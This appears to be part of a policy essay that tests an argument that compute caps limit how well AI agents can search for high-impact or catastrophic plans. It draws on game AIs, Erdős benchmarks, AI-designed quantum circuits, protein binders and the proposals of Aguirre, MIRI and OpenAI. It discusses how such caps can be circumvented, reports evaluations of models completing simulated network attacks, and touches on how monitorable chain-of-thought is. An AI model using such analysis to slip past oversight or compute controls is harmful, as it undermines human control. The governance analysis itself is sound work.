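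The real differences between interventions are probably smaller than the estimated ones, because estimates contain errors and the highest estimates are more likely to have errors in their favour. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, discovered in 2011 that mistakes in the 2006 report had made one deworming treatment look about a hundred times as cost-effective as it was. For this reason, Giving What We Can's *A discussion of the data on cost-effectiveness comparisons* no longer relies on the report's exact figures, but it says that the heavy-tailed pattern also appears in newer data. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best measurable interventions in a field are really about 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as the mean.

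A more serious limitation for the hardness argument is that doctors and researchers had already discarded many useless or impractical ideas before these 107 interventions were listed. The data therefore show that choosing well from a list of serious proposals is easy, but they are weak evidence of how often an unselected plan would work. An agent that can read the list does not need to repeat the earlier search.

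### Why competition removes cheap opportunities

The main reason to expect leverage to be hard to find is that other people are looking for it too. If there were an easy way to double one's money in a month, many people would already have used it, and their trades would have removed the profit.

A simple model shows how far this goes. Suppose each try at finding a profitable opportunity costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a success is worth *V*. Searching pays as long as *pV* is greater than *c*. People use up the easy opportunities first, so *p* falls until

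$$pV = c.$$

If each try costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, finding an opportunity takes 1/*p* tries on average and costs *c*/*p*. Competition raises this cost until it equals *V*, the value of the opportunity. For example, if a try costs $100 and a success is worth a million dollars, people stop searching when about one try in ten thousand succeeds.

This supports premise 1 of the hardness argument, that high-impact plans are rare, for plans that would make somebody rich. But how rare they are depends on how much each try cost the people who were searching. The opportunities they left because the search was too expensive are still available to a newcomer with lower costs. If the newcomer pays $1 for an equally good try, it would find a million-dollar opportunity for $10,000 on average.

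Competition is also weak where people are not rewarded for success. A charity can raise plenty of money for a programme that does little good, because its donors rarely see the results. *The best solutions are far more effective than others* (Todd, 2021) gives this weak link between impact and funding as one reason such large differences among charitable programmes persist.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

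Inventing something new is a way to avoid competition, because nobody has exploited it yet. Economists disagree about whether new inventions are becoming harder to find. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity, the growth that each researcher produces. Its main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

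The 2017 working paper behind the article reports how fast research productivity changed in several fields. Some rows give a range because there were two ways of counting the research:

| Field | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 1930–2015 | −5.3% |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% to −6.2% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% |
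| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
| Cancer survival | 1975–2006 | −5.7% to −0.6% |

Across the whole economy, research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep growth constant. But on one measure cotton research became more productive, and cancer research did too until the mid-1980s, which suggests that ideas in a field can become easier to find before they become harder. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this work and other papers, and finds that most of the evidence points to each improvement taking more research effort over time.

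Critics accept that research effort has grown much faster than productivity but explain the gap differently. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, take this position on American agriculture, one of the strongest examples in the original paper. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had increased. Firms' growth, after accounting for the growth in their patents, had declined.

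Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, describing an earlier version of that study, reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending rose by 50 per cent after 1977, though the data vary too much to be sure of the increase. Breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, tripled per dollar spent. The article concludes that firms still find ideas at the old rate but have more trouble turning them into sales.

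Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms may patent more of what they find. But *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), which does not rely on counting patents, also found no decline. Among American manufacturers, the productivity gain from each dollar of research grew between 1976 and 2018. The study also found signs that rivals' inventions make a firm's own obsolete sooner. This means gains don't last as long, but it doesn't make ideas harder to find, and an agent that wants a single large effect may not need the gain to last.

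Bloom and colleagues also define a steady flow of ideas as one that keeps *percentage* growth steady, so each idea has to add more than the last. Between 1971 and 2014 chip density doubled about 21 times, a roughly three-million-fold increase, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. The number of transistors added to a chip each year, per researcher, was about 165,000 times higher in 2014 than in 1971. The threshold for a high-impact action is usually an absolute amount, such as a million people without electricity, and by an absolute measure chip research became far more productive. In the economy as a whole, however, each researcher's contribution to the level of productivity fell more than tenfold.

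These figures all measure people and money rather than computation, although AI companies now also use computation to search for research ideas. The figures concern ideas that were new at the time, but a plan for a large effect can rely entirely on old ones, as the false Associated Press message did.

### Harmful actions that few people have tried

Competition uses up opportunities that many people want. It also uses up some harmful ones, because thieves and fraudsters search for them and banks and police then try to close them. Security researchers look for flaws in software so that its makers can fix them before anyone exploits them. Armies search for ways to destroy things, though they mostly want weapons they can control and that spare their own side.

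The competition argument is least reassuring about the actions that people would most want a compute cap to prevent. Few people have looked for ways to cause harm that may kill them too, because hardly anyone gains from it. Suppose ten thousand people have seriously tried to cause a certain kind of catastrophe and all have failed. Even if their attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the true success rate could still be almost three in ten thousand, so an agent that made ten thousand attempts could be very likely to succeed at least once. Hundreds of millions of people have looked for easy ways to get rich, and their failures are much stronger evidence that few such ways remain.

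People trying to help sometimes cause serious harm too. Of about 370 American social policies for which 80,000 Hours had estimates, 19 per cent left people worse off. For each dollar spent, the median harmful policy did 80 cents of damage, while the worst 2.5 per cent of harmful policies, or about two, did $140. Kokotajlo (2020) examines what it would mean for charity if harmful effects, like good ones, are heavy-tailed. Under a compute cap, heavy-tailed harms would mean that the chance of stumbling on a harmful action falls only slowly as the threshold for harm rises, though two policies are too few to show that it does.

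### Bostrom's easy nuclear weapons

How hard it is to cause a catastrophe depends partly on what technology makes possible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it.

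In his main thought experiment, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, a leading authority on the atom, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions. Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which made both reactors and bombs possible. Bombs later turned out to require material that is very difficult and expensive to produce.

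Szilard could have tried to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop their research without telling them why. Others would have made the same discovery, and before long any science student could have. Governments could have banned the materials, but people would have hidden some. Even if only a few people had wanted to destroy a city, many cities would have been lost. Bostrom writes of the real outcome, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

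The theorems of complexity theory, and P ≠ NP if it is true, would hold whether a nuclear bomb took a huge industrial programme or an afternoon in a kitchen to build. How hard a destructive action is depends on physics and on the tools people have, and nobody in 1933 could have worked it out from the general difficulty of search.

Search was only part of what made the atomic bomb hard to build. After 1945 everyone knew that a bomb was possible, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. Bostrom says it would have needed only another year or two without its spies. Producing the fissile material remained difficult, and today only nine states have nuclear weapons. That barrier limits the ability to act, so an agent with unlimited computation and a complete plan would still face it.

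The thought experiment shows only that destruction could have been easy. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, says he hasn't seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with any of the usual means, from guns to computer hacking. He also warns against basing policy on unlikely extremes. His objection matters for how strict a cap on computation should be, but it gives no reason to think that destruction will be as hard after the next discovery as it is now. If a discovery made destruction easier, a cap that had been strict enough could become too loose.

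Bostrom suggests partial protections such as background checks on laboratory staff, licences for amateur biologists, and having a few closely monitored firms provide sensitive laboratory services instead of selling the machines to anyone. These measures make a plan harder to carry out, so they can still help after someone has found and published it.

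## How more capable models need less search

A compute cap can become too loose as agents improve, even if nobody discovers an easier way to cause destruction. Premise 4 of the hardness argument is that the computation needed for the search does not fall faster than the cap tightens. Over the past few decades, the amount of search needed to solve a given problem has fallen quickly in games, mathematics and engineering design, so a fixed cap allows more each year. There are also problems that no model has solved with any amount of computation tried so far.

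### How training raises the hit rate

An untrained language model produces random strings, almost none of which are plans. Training makes the model more likely to produce text that resembles the training examples. Developers can then have the model attempt problems, keep the attempts that pass a check, and train the model on those, which makes successful attempts even more likely.

Training of this kind is *amortised search*. The developer runs the search once, and the model reuses the results with little further computation. If a model takes a billion tries in training to learn a method and then applies it to a million problems, that averages a thousand training tries per problem.

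The earlier agent, which can make a million independent tries, has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a high-impact plan if the hit rate is one in a billion. If training raises the hit rate to one in a million, the chance rises to 63 per cent. The cap would then have to be lowered to a thousand tries to bring the chance back down to 0.1 per cent.

A more capable model is often larger, so each try takes more computation. Suppose the new model needs a hundred times as much computation per plan. The same computation budget then allows 10,000 tries instead of a million, and the chance of success is 1 per cent. That is still ten times the old model's chance, because the hit rate rose by a larger factor than the computation per try.

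Training also helps an agent discard bad options early. A plan with twelve steps and ten options at each step can take $10^{12}$ forms. The number falls quickly if a model can rule out some of the options at every step:

| Options left at each step | Possible plans |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 5 | 244,140,625 |
| 3 | 531,441 |
| 2 | 4,096 |

An agent with a million tries can test every remaining plan once it has narrowed each of the twelve steps to three options. The right plan is among them only if the model has kept the right option at every step. A model that does so 95 per cent of the time at each step keeps the right plan 54 per cent of the time.

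The chances of getting each step right multiply, so a modest improvement at each step greatly raises the chance that the whole plan succeeds. An agent that picks the right option 10 per cent of the time gets all twelve steps right once in a trillion tries. At 50 per cent it succeeds once in 4,096 tries, and at 90 per cent more than once in four.

### Chess, Go and Hex

The longest record of learning replacing search comes from games. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on fast search and on rules that people had written. In 2018 DeepMind published the results of a thousand games between Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six, although it examined only about 60,000 positions per second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

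AlphaZero examined a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, but it did not use less computation. Judging by the size of its neural network, it needed roughly three billion operations per position, while Stockfish needed a few thousand. On that estimate, AlphaZero performed hundreds of times as many operations per second. A cap on operations would therefore have favoured Stockfish, even though a cap on positions would have favoured AlphaZero.

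In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to play chess without search. They used Stockfish to assess about 15 billion moves, spending a twentieth of a second on each, and trained the network to predict the assessments. The assessments alone took about 24 years of processor time. The network rated each available move without looking further ahead, and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Its rating against other programs was about 600 points lower. It used roughly a trillion operations to choose a move, probably more than each Stockfish search it was trained on.

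Search can still add a great deal to a trained network. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017. DeepMind rated the program about 2,100 points higher than the same network playing without search, and a player that far behind almost never wins.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much extra training reduces the computation needed for search. He trained many AlphaZero-style programs of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A program with ten times as much training computation could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation per game, down to a minimum of one position examined per move. At that rate, a program with a thousand times as much training computation would need only about 1/3,400 of the computation during play.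 A limit on computation during play would have to tighten by the same factor to keep the program from playing better.

Jones used small boards, and a Hex program can play itself millions of times, with the winner of each game always known. A developer who wants to train an agent to end epidemics has no comparable way to give it practice.

### Erdős problems with a fixed budget

Chess programs improve at a game whose rules never change, but a high-impact plan may require something new. Unsolved mathematical problems better test whether a model can find something new, because it cannot have learned the solution from its training data. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, most of them from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution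 by a person would merit a paper in a leading journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Two successes could be luck, but Adamczewski and Bloom also ran Astra repeatedly, sometimes with larger budgets or a different set-up. It solved three more:

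| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

On problems 74 and 126, all ten of Astra's attempts succeeded for less than $300, while the other four models' eight attempts all failed with $300 each. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about half as much as Astra per token (a word or part of a word), so it could write about twice as much for the same money, but this did not make up for its lower hit rate.

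Problem 1 is about subset sums. In the list 1, 2, 4, 8, every subset has a different total. Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest number in any such list of *n* whole numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works for all lists.

The prices in the table leave out failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate a cost of roughly $10,000 per solution, counting each failure at $300, since the main run cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions. Failed attempts in that run actually cost $545 to $572 each, because the researchers did not yet know Astra's prices and calculated its spending using GPT-5.6 Sol's. To correct for this, they did not count a solution to problem 1 that had cost $405.

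Astra's repeated attempts increased the total cost much faster than the number of problems solved. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The three solutions beyond the first two cost about $67,000 each, although some of that money was spent solving problems 74 and 126 again.

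These costs also include translating each argument into Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to an earlier Erdős problem, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. Epoch AI reports that the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to prove a known result that the Lean library lacked. A model may therefore find an argument within the budget but still fail the test because translating it would exceed the budget.

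### Simulated attacks on computer networks

In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, measuring the effects of a larger token budget and of a newer model. With ten million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. These averages include the attempts that failed early.

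Raising the budget from ten million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by at most 59 per cent. Capping the budget at ten million tokens instead of 100 million would therefore have removed at most 37 per cent of the steps. Over a year and a half, newer models increased the number of steps almost sixfold with no change in the budget.

AISI later reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, each using up to 100 million tokens. Including the failed attempts, this is at most about 330 million tokens per completed attack. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these figures probably overstate how well the models would do against a real company.

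### Quantum circuits and proteins

Researchers have also used models to search for better engineering designs. In October 2026, Andi Gu, Alek Kemeny, Susanne Yelin and Mikhail Lukin reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had designed quantum circuits for eight routine calculations in fields such as chemistry and number theory. A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations for a quantum computer. Claude wrote each design as a Python program, and a separate program checked whether it was correct and scored the resources it needed. Claude used the score to write the next design, and Business Standard reports that nobody intervened between rounds.

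The score was the number of qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive kind of operation. According to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*, Claude's designs for seven of the eight tasks needed fewer of both than the best published designs. The combined score fell by factors ranging from 4.1 to more than 9,100. For the eighth task, a kind of division, Claude worked for 53 hours and found a design with 17 times fewer gates but 12 per cent more qubits than the smallest earlier design.

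These multipliers depend on which design the researchers chose for comparison. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* notes that other earlier designs for the eighth task had fewer gates than the smallest one but needed many more qubits. A later paper, *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design* (2026), applies similar methods to pricing financial contracts and reports a 1.31-fold reduction in one example.

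The multipliers also compare finished circuits, so they don't include the work of finding those circuits. The 53 hours include the designs that Claude rejected during that run, but not the earlier experiments that helped the researchers set up the search. The Vanguard USA reports that in those experiments Claude doubted real improvements and favoured well-known approaches. The researchers therefore made it develop several approaches in parallel. Exame's *Como o Claude encontrou um atalho para a computação quântica* (2026) adds that they occasionally told it to search more widely.

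Quick checks made this search possible. Although the circuits are meant for quantum computers, ordinary computers can simulate the ones in this study. One design saves memory by allowing the calculation to fail in about one case in 10,000. *Claude Mythos 5 самостоятельно разработал квантовые схемы* (2026) reports that this rate comes from 403 million simulations, of which about 40,000 would have failed. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (2026), an independent study of many of the same tasks, also credits AI search combined with fast checking. Its researchers say they can already improve on the published circuits for three of these tasks, so neither search had found the best possible designs for those three.

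*Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026) describes how agents narrowed such a search. One agent was rewriting a 169-qubit design using moves that each act on a few qubits. It tried all of the roughly 128,000 two-qubit moves and found only one that helped. There are about 21 million three-qubit moves, but a move can simplify an operation only by cancelling something already in it, which left about 47,000 moves to consider. One of these, on three qubits, improved a design that no two-qubit move could improve.

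On each of the three problems in that study, the first successful submission by an agent was already better than the standard or published design. The researchers accepted only 19 submissions over six weeks, but they kept no record of rejected ones, so the number of failures is unknown. One of the standard designs was also easy to beat, since a simple greedy rule did better on every case they tested.

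Protein design gives a direct measure of hit rates outside computing. Drug developers look for binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, and have to test each candidate in a laboratory. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), 22 to 35 per cent of two Claude models' designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in a typical project. The models succeeded on 14 of 15 targets. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1* reports a rate of about 50 per cent for a later model on 12 targets.

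If every design had the same independent chance, a 95 per cent chance of at least one binder would take the following number of laboratory tests:

| Hit rate | Designs to test |
|---|---|
| 10–15% (typical project) | 19–29 |
| 22–35% (Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8) | 7–13 |
| 50% (Claude Mythos 5.1) | 5 |

All these hit rates include the failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that Anthropic reported its own results, though two outside laboratories tested the proteins. The three rates come from different sets of targets, and some targets are much harder than others. If the comparison is roughly right, better models have reduced the number of physical tests needed, which computation alone could not have done.

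### What a fixed cap allows after four years

Each comparison so far concerns one kind of task. A more general measure is how much less computation developers need each year to train a model to a given level of ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times less per year for AI in general, with the low figure from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) and the high one from Aaron Scher (2025). Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a range of 2 to 6.

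*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) reports slower rates for programs that classify images. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, fell by 97.7 per cent in seven years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, using data up to 2022, found that the requirement halved every nine months.

If a rate stays constant, its effect compounds. At 3 times a year, a fixed amount of training computation is worth 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as much after four years:

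| Estimate | Fall per year | Value of a fixed cap after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7 times | 9 times as much |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 2.5 times | 40 times as much |
| Ho and colleagues, language | 3 times | 81 times as much |
| Upper figure in Ellis-Mohr and colleagues | 6 times | 1,300 times as much |
| Scher, language | 60 times | 13 million times as much |

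If a training cap of $10^{25}$ operations has to fall by a factor of 3 each year to give the same protection, it will be about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ after four years. If it has to fall by a factor of 60 each year, it will be below $10^{18}$, which a consumer graphics chip can perform in a few hours. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable if one such chip can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model.

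A rate of 60 is unlikely to apply to a developer working under a cap. Scher measured how little computation later developers need to match a model that already exists, and those developers may have relied partly on the outputs of larger models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that many of the improvements behind the estimates for language models save a large share of the computation only in large training runs, so progress for small models has been much slower. If a cap keeps every run small, the value of the computation it allows may grow more slowly than the table suggests.

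The rates could also rise. Business Standard reported that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI now helps to develop them.

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability, and the performance effect is that everyone can train a better model for the same money. In their example, the cost of training an image classifier with 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Part of that saving came from cheaper chips, which would not help anyone under a cap on the number of operations.

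### Rising costs at the frontier

Reaching a given ability takes less computation over time, but developers keep using more computation to train the most advanced models. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite growth of 4 to 5 times a year. If finding high-impact plans requires abilities that no model has yet, training the first model that has them may take far more computation than anyone uses now.

A cap still makes a large difference because it prevents this growth. Suppose an uncapped developer quadruples its training computation each year, and everyone's training becomes three times as efficient each year. After four years, the uncapped developer has the equivalent of 256 × 81, or about 21,000, times the original training computation. A developer capped at the original amount has the equivalent of 81 times that amount. The capped developer is far behind, but it can now do things that the cap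 ruled out at the start.

Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Once someone has trained a model that makes good plans, limiting the computation per plan therefore does little to restrict it.

### When more computation adds little

More computation often improves results slowly. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a common pattern in which accuracy rises by the same amount each time computation increases tenfold. If a tenfold increase adds ten percentage points, raising accuracy from 50 to 80 per cent takes a thousand times as much computation.

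This pattern is compatible with the earlier rule that the chance of finding a rare plan is nearly proportional to the number of tries, because that rule describes a single problem with a low hit rate and the pattern describes a collection of problems. If the hit rates in a collection are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in ten to one in a million, each tenfold increase in tries solves about another fifth of the problems.

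Repeated sampling has diminishing returns, so solving the hardest problems this way takes a lot of computation. But diminishing returns also make a cap on computation less effective. If the last tenfold increase in computation raises the share of problems solved by only ten percentage points, a cap that prevents that increase lowers the share by only ten points.

Many of the Erdős problems remained unsolved despite extra computation. Besides its five successes, Astra made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, two to five at each, and solved none. If all 56 had the same hit rate, it would be below about 1.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The evidence about any single conjecture is weak, because even five failures in a row are compatible with a hit rate as high as 45 per cent. Further attempts might therefore have soon solved some of the conjectures.

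Some of the remaining problems were solved within two months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, counting solutions by people as well as by AI. Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs by a newer model. Adamczewski and Bloom had already complained that companies often announce such successes without giving the number of failures or the amount of computation. The release therefore shows that AI could solve several of the problems, but not that it could do so with little computation.

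The searches in mathematics and circuit design all used a program to check whether an attempt succeeded. Without one, developers cannot easily collect successful attempts to train on, so the hit rate may rise more slowly. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* limits its method to problems with exact and efficient checks. Nobody has such a check for a complete plan to end an epidemic or start a bank run. But many parts of such plans can be tested quickly, such as whether a piece of software runs or whether a message persuades its reader. Models can get better at those parts without practising the whole plan.

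## What a compute cap counts and what it leaves out

Premise 5 of the hardness argument is that the agent's search counts against the cap. Training already casts doubt on this premise, because a cap on an agent's tries leaves out the search its developer ran during training. Whether a cap covers a search depends on what the cap measures, which differs among the main proposals.

### What three proposals measure

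An agent's chance of finding a high-impact plan is at most *Np*, where *N* is the number of independent tries and *p* is the chance that any one try finds such a plan. A limit on training compute mainly reduces *p*, because a model with less training proposes worse plans. A limit on the compute used to run the model reduces *N*.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limiting both total computation and speed in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Countries that host AI systems would allow a total of at most $10^{27}$ operations for any output of a model, including both the model's training and its use. A second rule would limit a system to $10^{20}$ operations per second. At that speed, $10^{27}$ operations would take about 116 days.

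These limits allow a great deal of search. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs about $10^{14}$ operations to write a plan of 500 tokens, so $10^{27}$ operations are enough for ten trillion plans. For the chance of finding a high-impact plan among them to be only 0.1 per cent, such plans would have to be as rare as one in $10^{16}$. Aguirre mainly wants to prevent runaway development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He writes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to prevent less extreme systems that could still cause serious harm.

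Members of MIRI's technical governance team propose limiting only the computation used for training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need no permission. The ban's threshold is lower than the computation used to train some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. But people could keep using existing models, and the agreement would not limit how long those models search for a plan.

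In a separate post about these numbers, MIRI says it would rather limit what AI systems can do. But developers learn what a system can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one, whereas they can count operations in advance. Nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a dangerous system, so MIRI chose thresholds well below the number used to train the most advanced models.

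OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, rather than on compute. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to A News, and developers would set common benchmarks using perplexity and other tests.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text, and a lower value means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). On OpenAI's test data, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, and that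 the company expects further large changes between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the actual next token a geometric mean probability of 37 per cent. The figure is 47 per cent at 0.76 and 50 per cent at 0.69.

An advantage of limiting perplexity instead of training operations is that the limit does not become looser when a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus, of the evaluation group METR, who similarly considers perplexity a much better guide than computation alone because so much recent progress comes from efficiency.

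However, perplexity measures the model, not how long it runs. As The Vanguard USA notes, Pachocki himself acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, adds that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's values because they come from its internal code.

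A perplexity limit could still make a search easier to monitor, even though it doesn't limit how long the search can be. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning. A model held at a higher perplexity would have to do more of its searching in writing, where people or programs can read it.

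The proposals differ most in how they treat search at the time of use:

| Proposal | What it measures | Limit | Does it limit search at the time of use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human, total | Training and running a model, for any one output | $10^{27}$ operations | Yes |
| Keep the Future Human, rate | Running a model | $10^{20}$ operations per second | Only its speed |
| Scher and colleagues | Training | $10^{24}$ operations, with monitoring from $10^{22}$ | No |
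| OpenAI | Prediction of text, with other tests | For developers to agree | Not through perplexity |

### Running a model for longer instead of training it more

A limit on training matters less if a developer can make up for a smaller training run with more *inference*, the computation used to run a trained model. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord reports estimates that multiplying inference by 10 can improve performance as much as multiplying training computation by 3 to 10. If that held over four tenfold increases, multiplying inference by 10,000 would match multiplying training computation by 81 to 10,000. In Ord's own example, a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations might match one trained with 1,000 times as many ($10^{27}$) if it used 10,000 times as much inference.

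Whether it is worth running a smaller model for longer instead of training a larger one depends on how many answers someone needs. A model with 100 billion parameters takes about $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations to write 1,000 tokens. A long answer that takes ten thousand times as much computation needs $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or about half an hour at full speed on an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Training the larger model takes an extra $10^{27}$ operations, as many as 500 million of these long answers. A company that serves billions of them would save computation by training the larger model, but someone looking for a single plan would save far more by running the smaller model for longer. A training cap is therefore weakest against someone who needs only one plan, which is the case that matters most for the hardness argument.

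Ord says that performance often stops improving after inference computation has increased tenfold a few times, and that getting past such a plateau takes substantial research. Longer runs help most when the model can verify its answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming, so they would probably help less with a plan whose effects are hard to predict. Still, companies have been increasing the amount of computation a model can use before it reaches a plateau. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much as o1-mini, the company's smallest earlier reasoning model.

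Ord wants to keep training thresholds because the models with the most training also improve when they run for longer, and the most capable systems will probably use a lot of computation for both training and inference. He suggests that regulators could add a lower threshold for models whose later training prepares them for long reasoning, or test what models can do with a large inference budget. A lower threshold would cover more models but complicate the rules.

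### The same search under different accounts

Suppose an agent needs $10^{14}$ operations to write and check one plan, and one plan in a billion is high-impact. Finding a high-impact plan then takes $10^{23}$ operations on average. If the agent is capped at $10^{20}$ operations per output, about 28 hours of work for one H100, it can examine a million plans and has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a high-impact one.

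The chance changes if part of the search takes place outside that account:

| Where the search takes place | What the cap counts | What it leaves out | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does all of it | $10^{20}$ operations | Nothing | 0.1% |
| Training has raised the hit rate to one in a million | $10^{20}$ operations | The training | 63% |
| A person has narrowed the field a thousandfold | $10^{20}$ operations | The person's work | 63% |
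| A thousand agents search independently | $10^{20}$ operations for each | The total of $10^{23}$ | 63% |
| One agent searches for a thousand days | $10^{20}$ operations each day | The total of $10^{23}$ | 63% |
| Someone has published a plan that works | At most $10^{14}$ operations | The original search | Nearly 100% |

Training is the best-documented of these cases. Ord describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero stored the results of search in its network. The program played 25,000 games of Go against itself, using its network thousands of times to search ahead before each move. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had selected, and the improved network guided the next round of games. After 40 days and 29 million games, the network could play at a professional level without looking ahead. A cap on its computation per move would have counted almost none of the search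 used to train it.

Aguirre's total would include training, so in the example above it would add the training to the million tries. But a limit of $10^{27}$ operations is ten thousand times the computation used in the entire search, so counting the training makes no difference here. A complete count also needs a rule for indirect training, such as whether to include a large model's training when a small model learns from text the large model wrote. Aguirre wants a standards organisation to settle how to count the computation behind each output.

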